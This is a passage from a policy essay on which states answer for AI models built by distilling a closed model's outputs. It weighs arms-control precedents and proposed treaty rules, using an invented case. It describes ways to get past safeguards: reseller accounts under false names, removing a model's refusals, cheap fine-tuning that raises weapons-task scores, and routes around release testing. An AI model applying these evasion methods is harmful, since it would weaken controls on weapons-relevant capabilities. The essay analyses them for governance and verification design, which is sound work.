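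Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 that April. President Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, before the network became public. The resolution binds every UN member. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw such attempts. They must also control the "export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export" of related materials and set up controls on end users.

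The Khan affair is the best historical parallel for distillation. The Netherlands was like the provider state, since an outsider took its industry's knowledge and rebuilt the ability elsewhere. Pakistan was like the releasing state, since the ability spread from there. Its government said Khan had acted on his own, as a releasing state would say about a private developer. People criticised the Netherlands for lax security, but no international body held it responsible for Libya's centrifuges. The resolution that followed was aimed mostly at states that had no adequate controls on what left or crossed their territory.

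The resolution's definition of "related materials" limits how it applies to AI. The term means materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons the resolution covers or their delivery, and that are either covered by the relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. The United States removed closed models' weights from its list in November 2026, so the weights don't qualify through that list. A model's individual answer might qualify if it contained controlled technology. The resolution's separate duty to outlaw assistance doesn't depend on such a list, but it concerns help to people pursuing weapons, and Moonshot was trying to build a better programming model. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

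Viterbo (2022), in *Obligations Related to Transfers of CBRN Weapons and Dual-Use Items*, describes export controls as preventive measures that governments use to limit international trade. That description fits the middle of the Khan story, which involved factories, ships and invoices, better than the beginning, when Khan learned from a company's designs that he had legitimate access to.

#### Arms that end up with someone else

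Under Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, states involved in a transfer of conventional arms "shall take measures to prevent their diversion", meaning their loss to an unauthorised user. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand. It can examine the parties to the deal, ask for more documents or refuse permission. A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other governments and investigating.

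This treaty is the most useful of the four on what a provider state should do over time. It treats buyers with false papers as an ordinary risk of the trade and doesn't require the exporter to guarantee where the goods end up. But discovering a diversion creates a further duty: an exporter who learns that a customer's rifles are reaching a militia must take that into account when considering the next order.

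The Arms Trade Treaty doesn't legally apply to the distillation of AI models, because it covers tanks, missiles, small arms and similar weapons, with some rules for ammunition and parts. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. China joined in 2020.

### Where the comparison fails

Distillation sends nothing physical across a border, but this is its least important difference from conventional exports, since governments have controlled technical drawings and emailed designs for decades. The lack of a physical shipment does mean that customs officers cannot stop the transfer, and that a distiller can start again within hours of losing an account.

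A bigger problem is that the individual answers are harmless. Centrifuge parts can look innocent too, as the Malaysian factory's explanation shows, so export law makes a sale depend on who the buyer is and what the parts are for. A provider can ask a distiller the same questions, but an honest distiller would say only that it wants to train a model that is good at programming or science. The dangerous use would come later, from someone neither of them has met.

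Unlike a diverted rifle, which comes entirely from the exporter, a student model gets some of its ability from its own developer's training. Suppose a student scores 2.0 on a test of dangerous skills before it trains on a closed model's answers and 2.8 afterwards. An attacker who downloads it gets a model that scores 2.8, but the closed model added only 0.8. If the developer could have reached 2.6 with a freely available teacher, the provider's failure to stop the extraction made a difference of only 0.2. Following *Bosnia v. Serbia*, this would not excuse a state that had done nothing, but it would make compensation very unlikely.

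The old rules help least with copying. If 1,000 rifles are diverted to a militia, stopping the next shipment keeps the militia from getting more. But a developer needs to extract a model's capabilities only once, and after it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them without limit. Most of the measures that Article 11 suggests after discovery therefore come too late for that model, though they can still protect the next one. So the state's duty has to apply earlier, between the first sign of extraction and the release.

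### The provider state's defence

A provider state accused of breaking a weapons-assistance prohibition would start by pointing out that its company was deceived. The distillers used false names and resellers to get what the company had refused to sell them. They trained the student model, and a foreign company published it under a foreign government's jurisdiction. If a user eventually built a weapon, the distillers, the publisher and the user would each have made their own decisions outside the provider state's control.

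Requiring the provider state to prevent distillation altogether would also be absurd, because the only certain way to comply would be to stop its firms from selling access, at least to foreigners and perhaps to everyone. Nobody knows how to sell answers that can't be used for training. Governments that wanted to end such sales would presumably have said so explicitly. The ordinary reading is that a state must take reasonable care, and that care must still allow firms to serve honest customers, who make up most of the trade.

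The United States could point to a fair amount of care, including the help the White House promised companies in its April memo, the three agencies' September advisory and the new chip rule. American prosecutors cannot reach a distiller in Beijing, but they do act when they can reach someone. In 2024, for example, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

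The best part of the defence is that a government can know a great deal about a commercial grievance without knowing that anyone is about to get a weapon. A duty to prevent weapons assistance begins when there is a serious risk of it, and most of the known extraction was for programming, reasoning and office work. The summary of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes the campaigns as "threatening U.S. technological leadership" and doesn't mention weapons. Government testers had also found Kimi K3 far behind in cybersecurity.

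### What knowledge does to it

This defence gets weaker every month, and the United States can hardly say that it didn't know about the extraction. Public accusations of distillation go back to January 2025, and according to Just Security, the April memo stated that the government had its own information about the foreign entities responsible.

The state also has a harder time claiming that it didn't know about the danger. ASIS International quotes the April memo on the stripping of security protocols from distilled models. Anthropic has said publicly that harmful abilities can be transferred through harmless exchanges, and the chemistry experiment quantifies this. *Bosnia v. Serbia* didn't require Belgrade to know who would die or when. A government that knows large-scale extraction is continuing, has read that extraction can transfer dangerous skills, and expects the student models to be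 published with weak safeguards arguably "should normally have learned" of a serious risk.

Washington has much stronger means to act than Belgrade had. Belgrade had influence over a foreign army, whereas Washington has full legal authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department's June order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models makes it difficult to argue that the government had no means to act.

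By early December, the US government still relied mainly on advice, and federal law didn't require providers to verify their customers or act on a competitor's warning. The government couldn't count on the Entity List either, because its agencies say that Zhipu, already listed for other reasons, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

A state also can't excuse a failure by blaming its own law. The judges in *Bosnia v. Serbia* accepted that a state may act only within the limits of international law. Domestic limits are different, because the state can change them. The failure therefore isn't justified if antitrust law keeps providers from warning one another or Congress hasn't finished a bill.

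When one company improves its defences, a distiller can go to another, as Zhipu reportedly did, so the government can't rely on its most careful company to prevent distillation. Only the government can require every company to check its customers, since Anthropic has no such power over its competitors.

Better defenses against distillation won't reduce the capabilities of a model that is already public, which will contain as much chemistry knowledge in five years as it does today. Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as companies get better at blocking distillation, Axios reports. He may be right about a developer's ability to keep up with the frontier.

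On the evidence of 2026, the United States would probably still win this argument. The standard is manifest failure, and the United States has published warnings, tightened chip controls and begun to coordinate its companies, whereas Serbia did nothing. The same measures would look inadequate in late 2027 if extraction continued, tests showed that published student models gave real help with weapons, and customer checks were still voluntary.

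Making duties depend on knowledge rewards governments for not looking, because publishing what they know creates evidence against them. The words "should normally have learned" are there partly to prevent this. A state with several frontier developers, intelligence agencies and a testing institute would find it hard to argue convincingly that it did not know.

### The state with the last chance

The releasing state comes later in the chain, and its decision is simpler because it doesn't have to pick out distillers among millions of customers. Only a handful of companies on its territory train models capable enough to matter, and they announce their releases. A single order can stop a release before the weights are published, but not afterwards. In the terms of *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the state's capacity to influence is at its highest just before publication.

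China has certainly had notice of the accusations since the State Department's message in April, whether or not American agencies are right about what it knew before. But the accusations were largely about theft, so they didn't give China notice that a model can help with a pathogen. China's own AI safety framework of 2024 is better evidence of what it knows. The framework's advice on weapons material shows that officials recognised the danger, though they left the precaution optional.

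Beijing would have good replies. No treaty requires a state to test AI models before its companies publish them. Open models help scientists, small firms and people who defend networks, and the Biological Weapons Convention encourages scientific exchange. There is little evidence that a particular Chinese release would give an attacker much more help than existing open models. The United States is a releasing state too, since OpenAI and Amazon have published open-weight models, and its federal law doesn't require testing before release either.

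These points count strongly against the claim that China is in breach today. They would be much weaker if China had accepted a weapons-assistance prohibition. It would then have promised that AI would not help anyone build weapons, while letting companies publish models that it had never checked for that ability and could never recall. A test before release costs little compared with training the model, and the state has the legal power to require one, so it would be difficult to call such a requirement unreasonable.

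This duty applies whether or not the model was distilled. A dangerous model that Moonshot trained only on its own data would need the same test as one trained on Claude's answers. The releasing state therefore can't defend itself by disproving the American accusations, and the provider state can ask what tests were done without proving them.

Neither state can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. International law allows several states to be responsible for the same harm, each for its own failure, and the judges in the Srebrenica case expected every state with some influence to use it. If a provider state neglected its companies' customer checks and a releasing state let the model out without scrutiny, an injured country could complain about both.

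A government may learn too late that one of its companies has published a model with a serious weapons ability. It can ask hosting sites to take the file down, but its main option is to tell other governments what the model can do while they still have time to prepare. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania could not undo the laying of the mines, but the court held it responsible because it had not warned the ships sailing toward them.

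## How an agreement could count and check distilled models

Negotiators who wanted a binding rule on AI and weapons would have to choose which state answers for a distilled model. They have at least four options:

- An access rule: each state must make its firms secure access to their own models.
- A derivation rule: each state answers for any model derived from its firms' outputs.
- A declaration rule: each state must make developers declare the sources of their training data.
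- A testing rule: each state must test any model before someone releases the weights from its territory, whatever the model's origin.

### An invented case

This case is hypothetical. A firm in State A sells access to a model that refuses to help with weapons. Developers in State B want to train on its answers, but the firm doesn't sell to State B, so the developers pay resellers in State C. The resellers open 20,000 accounts under false names and collect ten million answers in 40 days, nearly all about programming, mathematics and ordinary chemistry. The developers train an open-weight student model on these answers and publish it. States A, B and C belong to the agreement, but State D doesn't.

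The members have agreed on a danger test of 200 tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can complete more than half of them is too dangerous to publish. As downloaded, the student refuses most of the tasks and completes 12%. It completes 44% with its refusals removed, and 58% after a little further training. Before it learned from State A's model, the same model completed 41% under the same treatment.

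If State A made its firm take reasonable care, the four rules give these results:

| Rule in force | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| Derivation | In breach | Compliant | Compliant |
| Declaration | Compliant | In breach if it let the developers hide the answers | Compliant |
| Testing | Compliant | In breach | Compliant |

### Securing access

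Under the access rule, State A's firm checked names and payment cards, watched for coordinated accounts and closed the ones it caught. It still lost ten million answers to distillation, but no known defence stops every distiller. State C has no AI firm, so it has nothing to secure.

Whether State B complies depends on how one reads the rule. A published model has no access controls, so a strict reading would make every open-weight release a breach, and State B would be unlikely to have signed such a rule. If the rule covers only models that their owners keep closed, State B has nothing to secure either. All three governments can then truthfully report full compliance even though anyone can download the student model.

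To find out how easily a distiller can get an account, an inspector in State A could buy access through resellers under made-up names, send requests that look like distillation, and record how long the accounts last. These test purchases would be more informative than randomly sampling accounts. If the firm has ten million accounts, the false ones make up 0.2% of them, and a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also discusses inference classifiers, programs similar to the filters companies already use to spot abuse. An inspector could run one on a sample of the firm's traffic to look for extraction.

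State A could cheat by writing strict rules and barely enforcing them, because its firm earns money from distillers. Nobody else can see the distillation campaigns that the firm fails to report. An honest state would have to demand identification from millions of ordinary customers and let inspectors see commercially sensitive records.

The access rule also needs to cover State C. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses a similar gap in a ban on dangerous research. Its example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The draft therefore forbids many forms of help, including funding, hosting and supplying tools, and requires each state to stop prohibited activity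 on its own territory. An agreement on distillation could similarly forbid reselling access under false names and trading in the transcripts. State C would then be in breach if it let its resellers work openly. However, State B, where the weights were released, would still be compliant.

### Answering for every descendant

The derivation rule counts the student as State A's model, so State A is in breach even though the resellers deceived its firm. This gives State A a strong reason to guard the firm's answers.

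Someone first has to prove that the student was trained on the output of State A's model, and even good watermark tests miss many students. The members also have to define "derived". The student scored 41% before training on State A's answers and 58% after, so it already had most of its ability. The definition also has to settle whether both states would be in breach if half of the ten million answers had come from a firm in another member state. The agreement could set a minimum share of the training data, but only the developers know how much data they used in total.

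To trace the student model, the inspector would need the firm's logs and secret watermark key, both of which are evidence against State A. State A could therefore cheat most easily by letting the firm delete old logs and stop watermarking. The rule gives State A a reason to obstruct tracing that it would otherwise want. A hostile government could also put State A in breach by having someone distil the firm's model and publish the result.

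An honest provider state faces open-ended liability for models distilled from other distilled models, models that lawful customers trained, and perhaps models that picked up the firm's answers from the web. A weaker duty would be more useful. When another member asks, a provider state must have its firms check a suspect model against their logs and watermarks and share the result. State A could then help with the investigation without proving itself in violation.

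### Declaring the data

The declaration rule requires developers to disclose distillation but doesn't prohibit it. If State B's developers declare that they bought ten million answers from State A's model through a reseller, they have complied with the rule, however dangerous the student model is. State B is in breach only if it lets them omit those answers from the declaration.

An inspector can check a declaration by rerunning part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data it used between them. The inspector picks a saved copy, trains it on the data declared for the next interval and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer used other data, the two won't match. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and three of them include such reruns. Four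 include cryptographic proofs of training, which would let a developer prove what it ran while revealing less. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such proofs don't yet exist in a form reliable enough for governments.

A rerun shows which text the developers used, but not who wrote it. The developers could label answers from State A's model "licensed programming data", or have their own model reword the answers and declare the result as its work. State A's firm could search the declared data for its model's past answers, comparing them by meaning to catch rewording. The search would have to be supervised, because the declared data and the past answers are both trade secrets. Even so, comparing two sets of text is easier than identifying a teacher model from its student's weights.

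Honest developers would have to show a rival's government how they build their models. American companies might object as strongly as Chinese ones, because a full list of sources would also help authors who want to sue them.

MIRI's draft already contains a declaration rule. A state must report any training run above $10^{22}$ operations in advance, with all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft to prevent superintelligence, and its article on training makes no separate provision for distillation. It would cover some distillation anyway. Suppose the ten million answers average 5,000 tokens and the student uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes

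$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, so State B would have to report the run. But if the developers keep only the best million answers, the run takes $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations and nobody has to report anything.

DeepSeek's largest R1 student would also have escaped, since training it on R1's answers took at most about $5.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, so they could repeat DeepSeek's training run in three or four days.

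The limit better suits the danger they had in mind. They note that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless, whereas distillation builds on a model already trained at a far larger scale. The draft sets a lower cap of $10^{23}$ operations for further training of existing models, but DeepSeek's run was at least 18 times smaller.

### Proposals built around chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare other proposals, including work by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford Martin's AI Governance Initiative. The measures they list are mostly ways to find, count and watch chips, such as on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, registries and satellites. None controls who queries a model, trains on its answers or publishes the weights. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately chose agreements that rely on hardware, so their list doesn't prove that every proposal ignores distillation.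 Two of the eight would check the identity of customers who rent chips, and an agreement could extend that check to customers who buy a model's answers.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to break an agreement must be under control. That's feasible while a violation takes thousands of chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above 10 megawatts, which holds about 10,000 H100s. But they find that the search for hidden chips is the first part of the system to fail as the number needed for a violation falls. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. State B's developers could do their fine-tuning with a few dozen of the untraced chips.

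*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, has the broader aim of checking compliance with rules on models, data and code. A rule about distilled data would fit that aim, but the paper focuses on large-scale development and deployment, which doesn't include a short fine-tuning run. An agreement that depends on finding the training run will probably miss State B's developers. Checks have a better chance of catching them while they are sending millions of queries, or when they announce the finished model.

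### Testing before release

State B is in breach of the testing rule because it allowed the student model to be released without the agreed test. The breach does not depend on where the model got its abilities.

Publishing the weights makes this rule unusually easy to check. The testers record a hash of the weights, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. After the release, any member can download the file, confirm that it matches the hash, and run the tests again. No foreign inspector has to read a company's customer records or enter its data centre.

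The tests have to cover what people can do to the model after they download it. The student would have scored 12% if State B had tested it the way its developers meant people to use it. With its refusals removed, it would have scored 44% and still passed. It reaches 58% only after further training. Removing refusals costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. Further training can also add abilities, as Kaunismaa and colleagues showed with harmless chemistry answers.

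The members would therefore have to agree on how hard the testers should try. They might allow the testers $50,000 of computing and the best teacher available at the time. Since teachers keep improving, the members might also want a safety margin and block anything above, say, 45%.

They also need a rule for close calls. With 200 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from chance alone. The student is eight points over the line, which is fairly clear, but a model that scores 52% might have a true score below it.

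Agreeing on the tasks would be harder than agreeing on the statistics. A realistic test of weapons skills contains things that governments keep secret, which a government might reveal by sharing its questions with a rival. If the members publish the questions, developers can train their models to fail them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk, that research on verification could teach people how to evade it. One solution is to publish the method and let each country's testing institute keep its own questions secret. Foreign testers could then bring their questions to a secure computer in State B, so developers there wouldn't have to send unreleased weights to a competitor's government.

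State B could still cheat by approving a dangerous student and hiding the score. Other members would discover this when they reran the tests, but by then the file would be public, so they need observers at the first test. Developers have other ways around the rule:

- They could publish the ten million answers as a dataset and let other people train the student.
- They could upload the weights anonymously and call it a leak.
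- They could send the untested weights to State D and publish them there.

The agreement could cover datasets and transfers abroad, and it could require developers to guard their unreleased weights. But it can't bind State D, and a model published there is available everywhere. Scher and colleagues propose that members refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using models through APIs. These measures would hinder State D's developers, though the ban on API access would face the same problem with resellers that State A's firm had.

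The testing rule can therefore work only if the states with the strongest developers join. Scher and colleagues consider most frontier AI development to be centred in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two would cover a large share of the models that matter. It would not cover a developer in State D who distils a closed model into a weaker published one. The tests with further training are meant to allow for such distillation, but only up to the agreed budget.

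### The burden on open research

Open-model researchers have good reason to object to this rule. A university group may not be able to pay for weapons tests or wait months for approval, and a government could use delays to hold back developers it dislikes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and respond as their abilities grew.

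Most open research would not need a new test, because researchers usually modify a model that someone else has published. Suppose testers have spent $50,000 training the original model further with a strong teacher, and it stayed below the limit. Someone who spends $2,000 adapting it to read medical scans can reasonably rely on that result. One test of the original could cover thousands of later projects. The government could pay for the test and promise an answer within 30 days.

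That leaves the companies that train large new models and give them away. Their models are already about three months behind the best closed ones, so a 30-day wait would seriously handicap them, and they could fairly complain if closed models weren't tested too. But they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and after months of training, a short delay to find out first is reasonable. The delay is also consistent with the NTIA's advice, since a model that passes faces no restriction.

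### Combining the rules and sharing warnings

The testing rule is the only one of the four that would have kept the student from being published. The other three are more useful as support for it. The agreement could require States A and C to take reasonable care over access, which would slow distillers down. It could also require State A to help trace suspect models, without making it liable for them. Developers could have to declare their data so that testers know the teacher, and therefore know better which abilities to look for, but only for models near the danger limit. In the invented case, State B would then be in breach for allowing the release, and States A and C would be in breach only if they had been careless.

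An agreement could also require states to warn one another when they detect extraction. The resellers in the invented case collect 250,000 answers a day. Suppose State A's firm notices on day 10 and State A's government warns States B and C on day 15, when the resellers have already collected 3.75 million answers. If State C closes the resellers on day 20, the developers end up with five million answers, about six times the number of examples in DeepSeek's training set for the R1 students. The warning comes too late to prevent a useful student, but State B learns well before the release that it should test the student, and can't claim afterwards that it didn't know.

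A good warning would name the model and give the dates, the number of requests and their subjects. Details of how the firm detected the accounts are more sensitive, because State B might pass them to its developers, who would then avoid the same mistakes. State A could send those details only to State C, which needs them to find the resellers. MIRI's draft similarly requires a state that discovers a training run above the limits to report it to a central technical body and halt the run.

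### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have made a start on warnings. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, two months after the inconclusive talks on distillation in Chengdu, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", their name for AI, and to set up a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't say what counts as an incident. The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Washington could argue that large-scale extraction belongs in that category, but Beijing calls distillation a normal commercial matter and would probably disagree.

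Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The main result on AI was an agreement, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

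BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety than Bessent describes in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned other safeguards only in passing and gave no commitment on distillation or open weights. He said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but the response he proposed was for American companies to stay ahead. A promise about military decisions would not apply to the invented case, because that case involves no military decisions.

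The American position makes foreign inspectors unlikely for now. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Michael Kratsios had warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington might more easily accept an arrangement in which each government tests its own developers' models by a shared method.

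Britain wants a broader agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, describes Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants governments to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement doesn't mention distillation or open weights, but the independent checks could include tests before release, and the incident reports could include warnings about extraction.

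Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the support of both the United States and China. The two countries could take a smaller step without waiting for the Compact by agreeing that large-scale extraction counts as an incident under the channel they announced in September.
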